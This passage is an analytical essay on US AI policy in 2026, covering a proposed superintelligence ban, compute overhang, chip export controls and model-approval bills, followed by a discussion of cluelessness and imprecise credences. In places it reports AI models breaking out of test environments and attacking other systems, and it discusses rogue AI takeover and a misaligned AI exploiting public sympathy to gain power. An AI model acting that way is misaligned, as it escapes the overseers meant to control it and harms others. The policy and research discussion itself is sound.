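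The second objection can hold even if every clause of a weak law reduces risk. As an invented example, suppose a weak law cuts risk by 1 percentage point and a strong one by 4, and the strong law has a 50% chance of passing if Congress does nothing now. Waiting then reduces risk by an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 points. If passing the weak law lowers the strong law's chance of passing to 20%, the expected reduction is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 points, so passing the weak law is worse than waiting. It is better than waiting only if the strong law still has more than a one-in-three chance of passing.

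The baseline also includes existing laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it would have overridden state AI laws.

### A legal slowdown or ban

The most drastic American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They unveiled the bill later that month, and it has not become law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety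 rules. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

Its supporters expect the following chain of effects:

law → American companies stop building stronger models → more time before dangerous AI arrives → better safeguards and institutions → lower risk

MIRI's team makes the strongest case for stopping AI development. It argues that developers are on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to control it, and that fixing this could take decades. The team rated four possible futures on the risks it most wants to avoid.

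| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the team's judgements, and the favourable ones are for a halt that the whole world observes. They would apply to an American ban only if it led to an international one. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but it would take effect in the United States whether or not other countries agreed.

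This is one reason Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, and wants a federal AI agency, but he objects to a permanent, unilateral ban.

The bill's definitions cause another problem. They cover any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having traits the bill would ban. If courts agreed, the law would take away products that people use every day, and the backlash could discredit milder rules too. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for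 the next Congress.

#### Unused computing power

The main technical objection to a pause is that it may only postpone progress and make it more abrupt. If companies keep buying chips and developing better algorithms while they are barred from training stronger models, they will have a large stock of both, called an *overhang*, when the pause ends. The first models trained after the pause could then be far more capable than the last ones before it, leaving little time to notice and fix new problems.

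How serious this is depends on how much progress accumulates. Suppose that in a normal year chips multiply the available computing power by 2.5 and better algorithms make each unit four times as useful. Effective computing power then grows tenfold. Let *k* be the share of normal progress that builds up unused during a pause:

k = log(yearly growth during the pause) ÷ log(10).

If chip purchases continue but work on algorithms stops, growth is 2.5-fold and *k* is about 0.4. During a 24-month pause, 0.4 × 24 = 9.6 months of progress would build up, which companies could use almost at once when the pause ended. Subsequent models would arrive 24 − 9.6 = 14.4 months later than without the pause.

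The pause gives safety researchers 24 more months of work with today's models but 9.6 fewer with better ones. This helps safety research overall if a month with the better models is worth less than 24 ÷ 9.6 = 2.5 months with today's. In general, the break-even ratio is 1 ÷ *k*. All growth rates here and in the table are illustrative.

| What continues during the pause | Jump in effective computing power afterwards | Lasting delay | Break-even ratio |
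|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms at full speed | 100-fold | None | 1 |
| Chips at full speed, algorithms at half | 25-fold | 7 months | 1.4 |
| Chips only | about 6-fold | 14 months | 2.5 |
| Chips only, growing 1.5-fold a year | about 2-fold | 20 months | 5.7 |
| Nothing | None | 24 months | No limit |

The argument is therefore strong against a law that only forbids large training runs, and much weaker against one that also limits research. Amodei claims that safety researchers learn far more from capable models, which amounts to claiming that the ratio is high. If he is right, the pause has to hold back chips or algorithms as well as training, or it could leave the world less prepared than before.

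A government can also control how a pause ends. If it raises the limits gradually, companies can't suddenly use everything they stockpiled during the pause. A jump in AI capabilities is most likely if a new government repeals the law overnight, so political backlash could make an otherwise helpful pause harmful.

Several proposals try to slow research directly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with a temporary pause during which companies spend all their computing power on serving customers. Companies could later resume training if they reserved minimum shares of that power for other uses, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, to stop them from passing off ordinary research as safety work. Another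 option is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

A California bill, SB 27, uses similar methods. Introduced on 7 December 2026, it would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research, and make them wait before using a new model to speed up that research. It would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on such research and have trained a sufficiently large model. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and disclose that they advised one of its co-sponsors.

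Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, though he says in *RTFB* (2026) that he would not have done so a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that officials would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI systems could be improving themselves in earnest within a year, and that the risk of a badly run law is worth taking. He could have changed his mind without expecting officials to run the law any better, because going without it has become more dangerous.

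#### Development moving abroad

If American companies slow down, foreign ones may overtake them. Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies *distil* American models, which means training their own models on the outputs of more capable ones, and may also steal models and algorithms. If American models were less advanced, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

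Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese developers are 9 months behind when American ones stop for 24 months. If the Chinese developers keep up their normal speed, they catch up after 9 months and end the pause 15 months ahead. If they slow to half speed because they no longer have American models to copy, they end it 3 months ahead. They stay behind only if their speed falls below 9 ÷ 24, or about 38% of normal.

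A partial slowdown is much safer in this respect. If the law halves American speed, American companies still make 12 months of progress in those 24 months, and Chinese companies overtake them only if they keep more than (9 + 12) ÷ 24, or about 88%, of their normal speed. A modest dependence on American models would prevent that. The argument from copying therefore supports the gradual measures of Lifland and colleagues much more strongly than an outright stop.

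Being overtaken also matters less if the new leader is equally careful, or if it responds by slowing down. Measuring Chinese models today can't show how the Chinese government would respond to an American ban. It might see a chance to take the lead, or it might take the ban as proof that American officials really are afraid of the technology. To judge whether the ban would help or harm, one would most want to know how the Chinese government would respond, how much progress would accumulate during the ban, and how much safety researchers can still learn from existing models.

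### Export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of the controls hope for this sequence:

fewer advanced chips → less computing power for Chinese developers → a wider American lead → more room for caution → lower risk

Export controls on advanced chips could lower risk. Training frontier models takes many thousands of these chips, so a country that can't buy them has trouble keeping up. With a wide lead, American developers could stop to fix a dangerous model without falling behind. MIRI's team also thinks control over specialised chips could be a way to enforce an international halt, and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes export controls among its tools for preventing superintelligence abroad.

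But a lead improves safety only if developers use the time to be more careful. Suppose the controls widen the American lead over China from 6 months to 12, while the leading American company is only 2 months ahead of another American company. The leading company can still wait only about 2 months without losing its lead, the same as before the controls. The extra 6 months help only if American developers slow down together, under a law or an agreement.

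The controls can also raise risk. They give Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, which then have more money to improve their chips. If China develops its own chip industry, other countries can no longer limit its AI by limiting sales, and an international halt becomes harder to enforce. The controls may also persuade Chinese leaders that the United States wants to hold their country back, whatever it says about safety, and make them less willing to sign a treaty.

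A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects could balance. Suppose each month of caution lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points, as in the earlier example of a company, and a treaty would lower it by 5 points. If the controls reduce the chance of a treaty from 30% to 20%, they add 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points of risk. They then help overall if American developers use more than 2.5 of the extra 6 months for caution. If the controls instead give China a reason to negotiate, because it wants the chips, the treaty becomes more likely and both effects lower the risk. Even the direction of the effect on a treaty is open to dispute.

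#### Evidence on chips and models

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. This suggests that Chinese production was still a serious constraint. A month earlier Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had called the controls a failure and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years.

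Both men had a stake in how people judged the controls, but both could be right, because Chinese chipmakers can win a larger share of a market that is short of chips. Huang's figure is evidence that the controls helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. It can't show how much those competitors would have grown without the controls, and China wanted to make its own advanced chips long before 2022.

Individual models are even harder to interpret as evidence about export controls. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first version of the controls, and the United States banned its sale to China a year after introducing them. The first rules allowed the chips DeepSeek used, and nobody can observe what the company would have built with ten times as many, so V3 doesn't prove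 that the controls don't work, although some people took it as proof.

Smuggling makes the remaining effect uncertain. In early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Huang said he had been unaware of the diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Estimates of China's total computing power are bound to be rough if Nvidia and Congress can't agree on where one customer's chips went.

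Better counts of the chips in China would still help. An inspector can check whether chips are in the data centre where the buyer said they would be, and analysts can estimate how many a Chinese factory makes. Suppose Chinese companies would have had 100 units of computing power without the controls, and with them have 40 units from legal imports and domestic chips. If smugglers bring in 10 more, the controls have halved the total, but if smugglers bring in 50, the controls have cut it by only a tenth. The damage to relations between the US and China is probably much the same in both cases. The next most useful things to know would be how much of China's domestic production the controls have caused, and whether American developers would slow down if they had a longer lead.

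### Approval before release and evaluators inside companies

A government can also let development continue but require someone outside the company to check each model. As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills of this kind, but none had become law. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

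| Bill | Status | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version, no Republican formally on it | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

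The intended effect is fairly simple:

company submits a model → evaluators look for dangers → the company fixes them or the government blocks the model → fewer dangerous models in use → lower risk

Recent events give good reason for such checks. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, points out that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and attack other companies' systems. According to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the legislation would create emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many others wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent evaluations, since companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like (ARI, 2026).

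The bills differ importantly on whether models must be tested before internal use. A law that covered only public release would let a company use a blocked model in its own research, just as it can when it delays a release voluntarily. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before the company used them internally. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would make the act partly a slowdown law, so the arguments about unused computing power and foreign rivals apply to it too.

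#### How approval could do harm

A government's approval could make everyone else less careful. Suppose a company's own tests catch 60% of dangerous models and miss 40%. A law then adds government evaluators who catch 30% of those the company misses. If the company keeps up its own tests, only 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% get through. But if it relies on the evaluators and its own tests now catch only 40%, then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% get through, slightly more than before the law. The law reduces the share that gets through only if the company's tests still catch more than about 43%. These figures are invented too, and the result would be worse if the evaluators tended to miss the same dangers as the company. The SAFE AI Act tries to prevent this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, so companies would still have a reason to look for faults themselves.

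Evaluators could also leak what they learn. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the technology trade group NetChoice warned that the audits in one bill could expose trade secrets. NetChoice's concern was commercial, but a leak would also matter for safety if it revealed a faster way to train models. The bill's penalty of $1 million per violation may also be too low to ensure disclosure, since a company with billions of dollars in revenue might rather pay it than report a fault that would delay its best product.

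A government that can block any model also gains power over the companies, and a later administration might use that power to punish critics or favour a supporter's firm. Lifland and colleagues prefer a system in which outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a limit. They admit that this system is also vulnerable to malicious or incompetent officials, because assessing risk is subjective.

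Their example of a limit, an existential risk of less than 1% per month, also shows why the details matter. A company that stayed just below it for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). If five companies did so and their risks were independent, the total would be about 45%. This limit would be far too loose to make anyone safe, but it might still help if the companies would otherwise take larger risks.

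#### Evidence on evaluation

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach into law, so requiring approval before release is a smaller change than it sounds. The White House has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Compared with current policy, the act's main benefit may be to make the checks harder for a future president to drop.

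Timing could limit the SAFE AI Act's benefit. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, as METR estimates, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. The evaluators might start work only after the models they were most needed for had arrived.

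However, the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers to inspect, and suggests that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also stressed that monitors inside the companies should be "truly independent", though the MONITOR Act he later introduced relies on private verifiers. A verifier that depends on AI companies for its income has a reason to be lenient, while a government office may struggle to pay enough to hire good evaluators.

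Researchers could test how good the evaluators are by giving them models with deliberately planted dangerous faults and counting how many they find. They could also check whether companies' own testing teams shrink after the law takes effect. The law very probably lowers risk if evaluators find many faults that the companies missed, the companies keep testing, and the law covers internal use. It may raise risk if evaluators find few faults and everyone treats their approval as proof of safety.

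### Measurements and forecasts of rivals

The three policies differ in how much one could learn by trying them.

| Policy | What measurement could show | What depends on rivals' responses |
|---|---|---|
| Legal slowdown or ban | How much computing power and algorithmic progress builds up | Whether China races ahead, slows down or joins an agreement |
| Chip export controls | How many advanced chips China gets or makes | Whether China becomes more or less willing to negotiate |
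| Approval and evaluators | How many dangerous faults evaluators find, and how long approval takes | Whether developers and customers move to countries with looser rules |

Release approval is the easiest of these policies to check, because most of its effects happen inside a few companies that the government can inspect. Officials could discover within a year or two that testing was missing problems, and hire better evaluators. But being easier to check doesn't make it more beneficial than the other policies. A country might run an excellent testing programme and still lose control of a model whose dangers no test could have revealed.

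The most important disputes about a ban and about export controls are over what the Chinese government would do, and trying either policy to find out may have effects that can't be reversed. If an American ban starts a race that China wins, ending the ban won't restore the American lead. If controls have already led China to build its own chip industry, lifting them won't make that industry disappear. Data on chips and models can rule out some claims, such as that no advanced chips reach China, but people who agree on the data may still expect opposite responses from the Chinese government.

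The effects of each policy also depend on the other. A slowdown law is less likely to let China take the lead if export controls have already widened the American one, and export controls do more for safety if a slowdown law makes American companies use the extra time. So someone who would reject each policy on its own might still have good reason to support both together. The combination would also give Chinese leaders two reasons to respond, since the United States would be limiting their access to chips while asking them to limit their AI.

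## Could the long-run effects be too unclear to compare any two actions?

When there are opposite forecasts of how the Chinese government would respond to an American ban on superintelligence, a practical person acts on the likelier one and accepts the risk of being wrong. Philosophers who worry about cluelessness think nobody is justified in judging either forecast likelier, because the reasons on each side are too hard to weigh against each other. They think the same problem applies to the long-run effects of nearly everything we do. If they are right, we have no justified view on whether the ban would make the long-run future better than doing nothing would.

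### Simple and complex cluelessness

James Lenman raised the problem in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), as an objection to the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. He imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, and spares her on a whim. She is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so sparing her may have been the worst thing the bandit ever did, judged by all its consequences. Lenman thinks we are all in the same position, because almost anything we do changes who meets whom and when children are conceived, and those changes spread through every later generation.

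Hilary Greaves answered in *Cluelessness* (2016) that much of this ignorance is harmless. Suppose you are deciding whether to help someone across a road. Helping might delay a driver and so lead, generations later, to the birth of a tyrant. It might also prevent such a birth, and you have no reason to think either more likely. If both chances are one in a billion, they cancel and leave the expected value of helping unchanged. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*, where you don't know how things will turn out but can still say which action is better in expectation.

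*Complex cluelessness* arises without that symmetry, when you have particular reasons to think one action's unforeseen effects would tend to be better than another's, other reasons to think they would tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. People even disagree about whether saving lives makes the population larger in the end, since parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer.

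A law on AI has effects of both kinds. By changing which officials work late, it eventually changes who is born, and those effects plausibly cancel out. Its effects on how rival countries behave don't cancel out, because Muehlhauser and others can describe in some detail how stricter American rules might reduce the risk of catastrophe and how they might raise it.

### Ranges in place of single probabilities

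Someone who assigns a single probability to each outcome can always compare two actions, so cluelessness requires a different account of belief. One such account uses *imprecise credences*, which are degrees of belief represented by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives the example of a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, because nobody's evidence about the weather supports eight digits.

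MacAskill (2019) gave an example about AI in *Ask Me Anything!*, an online question-and-answer session. Jane is deciding whether to join the safety team at DeepMind. She is confident that speeding up AI development would be bad, but unsure whether taking the job would speed it up or slow it down. Her credence that the job would speed up development is the whole range from 40% to 60%.

Suppose that speeding up AI does 10 units of harm and slowing it down does 10 units of good (invented figures). If *p* is the probability that the job speeds AI up, its expected value is

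(1 − p) × 10 − p × 10 = 10 − 20p.

At 40% the job is worth +2 units, and at 60% it is worth −2. So Jane should take the job on some of the probabilities she considers reasonable, and refuse it on others.

Defenders of imprecise credences take the range to mean that Jane's evidence doesn't single out any number, so there is no exact credence, such as 47%, for her to discover by thinking harder. The ends of the range are vague as well, and she could just as reasonably have said 39% to 61%. DiGiovanni, who defends ranges, admits this, but he thinks setting rough bounds on a vague belief is less arbitrary than picking one number within them.

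If Jane thought the job was worth exactly 0 units, she would be *indifferent*, and any small added benefit would be reason enough to take it. Suppose the salary would let her donate enough to do 0.1 units of good. With Jane's range, this only moves the expected value from between −2 and +2 to between −1.9 and +2.1, so she still can't tell whether taking the job is better. The two options are *incomparable*, which means that neither is better and they aren't equally good. So someone can hold that no two actions are comparable without claiming that they are all exactly equally good, which would be an absurd coincidence.

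We can sometimes tell which of two actions is better even when we only know a range for the value of each. Suppose DeepMind offers Jane a second safety job that would have exactly the same effect on the pace of AI and do 1 extra unit of good. It is worth 11 − 20*p*, which is between −1 and +3. That overlaps with the range for the first job, but the second job is better by 1 unit whatever *p* is, so she should prefer it. One action is better than another if its expected value is higher for every probability in the range, and this is easier to establish when both actions depend on the same unknowns. That may be the case for a company choosing between two ways of testing the same model, but probably not for one choosing between building the model and stopping.

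Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020) uses this test as a rule for choosing, called *maximality*, which permits an action unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability distribution in the set. Mogensen argues that our beliefs about the far future should be very imprecise. If so, the rule permits giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants the wishes of seriously ill children, instead of to a malaria charity. The malaria charity saves far more lives in the short run for the same money, but that difference is small compared with the range of possible long-run effects. MacAskill similarly concluded that for a longtermist with imprecise credences and a permissive rule, "almost all serious contenders for actions are permissible".

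### Consequences nobody has thought of

Jane knows what she is unsure about. DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that most of us are in a worse position because of *unawareness*. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to us, and we can picture others, such as "humans stay in control", only in outline.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises.

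1. The normative premise is about justification. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
2. The conceptual premise is that if our picture of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no such grounds. Any precise expected value would be arbitrary, and so would an informal best guess about which action comes out ahead.
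3. According to the empirical premise, our picture really is that coarse for any pair of actions.

Concern for the good of everyone therefore doesn't justify preferring any action to any other. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, so DiGiovanni doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

Greaves and MacAskill suggested treating unawareness as ordinary uncertainty. A decision-maker can add a catch-all outcome, meaning "everything I haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value. DiGiovanni objects that this leaves out the hard part. Someone who bets on a die knows all six faces and what each one pays, but the catch-all has no stated value. Suppose the known outcomes of a grant have an 80% chance of occurring and are worth +5 units on average, and the catch-all has the other 20% (invented figures). The grant then does good overall if the catch-all is worth more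 than −20 units, because 0.8 × 5 = 0.2 × 20, but we can't tell from the known outcomes whether it is.

Richard Chappell and Mogensen have both challenged the normative premise, suggesting that some actions are so obviously better than others that we should reject any argument to the contrary, however plausible its premises. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see that one action has better total consequences. That judgement is only as good as our grasp of the consequences, which here include the fate of everyone who will ever live. This reply is stronger against intuitions about distant effects than against the thought that such a sweeping argument probably contains a mistake.

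### A model of one kind of safety research

To show what the argument means in practice, DiGiovanni modelled research on *AI control*, which tries to stop AI systems from doing serious harm even if they have the wrong goals. He assumes that the world will soon lock in one of four kinds of future, and that the research matters only by changing their probabilities:

change in value = sum over the four futures of (change in probability × value).

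He calls his estimates wild guesses.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI colonises space | −0.020 to +0.010 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans colonise space | −0.005 to +0.010 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans colonise space | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The last row includes wars that leave nobody on Earth able to colonise space. The row's value could be high because an alien civilisation might settle the same region instead, and might use it well.

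DiGiovanni then picked three pairs of cases from these ranges. Each cell in the next table shows a change in probability multiplied by a value.

| Case | Rogue AI | Benevolent humans | Malevolent humans | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 2.0 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | +0.0058 |
| 1b | −0.020 × 0.7 | +0.010 × 0.2 | +0.001 × −0.2 | +0.009 × 0 | −0.0122 |
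| 2a | −0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.010 × 0.5 | +0.0005 |
| 2b | +0.005 × 0 | +0.010 × 0.6 | +0.005 × −0.1 | −0.020 × 0.5 | −0.0045 |
| 3a | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.002 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | 0 × −0.2 | +0.0010 |
| 3b | −0.002 × 0.1 | +0.0004 × 0.6 | 0 × −0.5 | +0.0016 × −0.2 | −0.0003 |

In case 1a the total is −0.014 + 0.020 − 0.0002 + 0 = +0.0058. The research makes an AI takeover two percentage points less likely, but only half of that probability goes to benevolent humans. The research therefore breaks even when benevolent human rule is worth 1.42, about twice the value of rogue AI. Case 1b differs only in how good benevolent human rule would be, since humans might turn out to be stubborn about philosophy or worse than AI systems at cooperating.

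In case 2b, the research backfires and makes a takeover more likely. In case 3b, the risk of takeover falls just as it does in 3a, but most of that probability shifts to other bad futures, such as a war.

DiGiovanni rejects both averaging the six totals and trusting whichever case sounds most realistic, because we have no evidence of how much weight each case deserves.

The arithmetic resembles the break-even calculation for Anthropic, in which any of four inputs could reverse the conclusion. DiGiovanni also claims that we can't justify narrowing the ranges enough to get an answer, but this is an assumption of the model and isn't proved by it. If we were sure that benevolent human rule was worth at least 1.5, all six totals would be positive, although other combinations within the ranges would still be negative. The result depends heavily on whether 0.2 is a reasonable value for a future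 run by benevolent people when the same table allows a value of 0.7 for rogue AI.

Greaves and MacAskill think reasonable ranges are much narrower. They doubt that any reasonable set of beliefs includes one on which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they badly underestimate the risk that such work could backfire.

### Do precise guesses work better?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the 2019 discussion, objected to Jane's range. He called 40% to 60% an "awfully (in)convenient interval", because its midpoint is exactly the probability at which the job is worth nothing. With almost any other range, averaging would give an answer. A range of 30% to 60% averages 45%, which makes the job worth +1. But Jane's defenders don't think she should average, because averaging treats every part of the range as equally plausible, which her evidence doesn't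 support either. Without averaging, she still couldn't tell whether the job's value is positive or negative if her range were 30% to 60%. She could if it were 30% to 45%, because the job would then be worth between +1 and +4.

Shulman's main objection was that, in practice, replacing numbers with coarse ranges makes predictions and decisions worse. He cited Jeffrey Friedman's book *War and Chance*, which presents data on how much accuracy forecasts of international politics lose when they are made coarser. Gregory Lewis agrees that people like us decide better when we settle on a number. He adds that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and that judging which actions are best is similar enough that our guesses about it are also better than nothing.

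DiGiovanni argues that if "better decisions" means better results on average over many past decisions, we have to choose how much each kind of decision counts, which already assumes the kind of precise weighting in dispute. In response to Lewis's argument, DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records are weak evidence that our hunches about the long run track the truth. But he says our hunches may also track other things, such as which ideas we find interesting, and he sees no clear way to weigh one against the other.

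Shulman and Lewis are probably right to favour precise guesses on questions that someone will eventually score. A forecaster who says 63% and means it gives us more information than one who says "somewhere between 40 and 80". But forecasting records cover only events, not how good a whole future would be, which weakens the case for precise guesses about the long run. DiGiovanni's position lacks this kind of evidence too, since nobody has shown that people who suspend judgement about the long run make better choices.

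There is also a theoretical case for precision. Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone is offered two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. If the person's credence in the claim runs from 10% to 80%, the first bet's expected value runs from +$12.50 to −$5 and the second's from −$7.50 to +$10. Because both ranges include positive and negative values, a permissive rule applied to one bet at a time lets this person refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

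DiGiovanni's answer to a related argument also works here. A person who finds two options incomparable can pick whichever one avoids the loss without violating any preference. Someone with imprecise credences can therefore avoid the loss, but only if they consider the bets together.

Others say we can't avoid comparing actions, because we have to choose one. Nate Soares of MIRI imagines being forced at gunpoint to name a precise minute, and says one should then pick it as well as one can. DiGiovanni agrees that Jane must either take the job or refuse it, but denies that this gives her an impartial reason for either choice, just as having to pick one of two identical tins in a shop doesn't make one of them better.

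### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

If the effects we haven't thought of are as likely to be good as bad, we could ignore them and decide based on the ones we know. MacAskill takes this view of the effects of changing who is born, and Soares has said something similar about unforeseeable events in general.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad on balance is different from knowing that they cancel out. Someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might assume that the campaign's unknown effects cancel out, then learn that a misaligned AI could exploit public sympathy for AI systems to gain power. This harm matters in itself, but discovering it should also change what the campaigner expects of the effects still unknown, because a movement that missed one harm of this kind may have missed others. The campaigner therefore can't expect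 the remaining unknown effects to cancel out both before and after the discovery, and it's unclear how much that expectation should change.

Robi Rahman, commenting on the 2026 essay, thought this was good news for anyone who wants to act, because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them. DiGiovanni answered that we have many such clues and they conflict. For example, the history of technology might suggest that unforeseen harms are usually larger than unforeseen benefits. But people may notice reasons against acting more readily than reasons for it, which would mean that the undiscovered effects are mostly good. Nobody knows how to combine these two clues into a single correction.

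A decision-maker doesn't need the unknown effects to cancel exactly, though he is right that exact cancellation would need an argument. If a project's known effects are worth +4 units and its unknown effects between −1 and +1, the project does good overall. If the unknown effects are worth between −10 and +10, we can't tell whether it does. For most serious proposals about AI, the dispute is over how large the unknown effects are compared with the known ones.

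Shulman thinks people exaggerate how many considerations bear on a choice. In his experience, those who say there are thousands never produce them, and a serious search finds a manageable list. He would expect the same of Jane's decision. If a hundred informed people look for ways a project could backfire and find three, a fourth is less likely to exist than it seemed before they looked. This evidence is weaker if all hundred read the same authors, as many people in AI safety do.

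### Would ordinary decisions survive?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objects that even simple real-world decisions have the features DiGiovanni describes. When we consider changing jobs, for example, we can't model the consequences precisely, and some have never occurred to us. We presumably aren't clueless about such decisions, so it isn't clear why we should be clueless about what is good for everyone.

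For DiGiovanni, long-run effects are too unclear to compare two actions when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Someone about to eat a sandwich can't rule out every way it might kill them, but they understand roughly how sandwiches and bodies work and have eaten thousands of sandwiches without dying, so every sensible way of filling in the details leads to the same verdict. We understand far less about what shapes the long-run future, and new ideas have repeatedly reversed our conclusions about it.

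This difference is real, but it is one of degree, so there should be cases in between. Jim Buhler's short story about them follows a train from clear decisions to hopeless ones. At the first station, the passengers must decide whether to press a button that is certain to make humanity extinct. Someone who thinks extinction would be bad can safely decline. Further along, they must decide whether to stop a superintelligent AI that is trying to wipe out humanity, then bioengineers and later a president with the same aim. Much later, they consider trying to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously.

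The same doubt grows at each stop, because preventing an attack could leave humanity less safe in the long run. Putting out small forest fires can let dry wood build up and make later fires worse. A civilisation that survived a failed attack might likewise become better at avoiding the next one. This doubt is negligible for the superintelligent AI, which would probably succeed, but matters more for an attacker who would probably fail. Buhler's traveller loses the ability to tell which action is better before reaching any decision that a real person faces, but can't say exactly where this happened.

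Buhler is sympathetic to DiGiovanni, and the story leaves most of DiGiovanni's argument intact. It does rule out the claim that nobody could ever compare two actions impartially. The remaining claim, that people today can't make such a comparison for any choice they actually face, has to be shown separately for each kind of choice. Asked in the summer of 2026 whether we are always clueless, DiGiovanni said that we "probably" are at present, for any two actions. He thought it plausible that much more evidence and better theories would make some comparisons possible, though getting them seemed very hard.

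### Learning from past reversals

Greaves and MacAskill, who defend longtermism, give one of the best examples against it. They imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wants to improve the far future. This person would probably not have thought of the benefits of science, and so would have missed the huge value of making the scientific and industrial revolutions happen sooner. He or she might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. We may be missing something just as important when we compare actions today.

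DiGiovanni argues that people trying to do the most good should expect to find more considerations that reverse their conclusions, because they have repeatedly found them in the past. Faster technological progress and early warnings about AI both looked helpful until critics pointed out how they might do harm. People have also kept finding larger groups to worry about, moving from the global poor to farmed animals, then to wild animals and future generations, with each group numerous enough to outweigh the one before.

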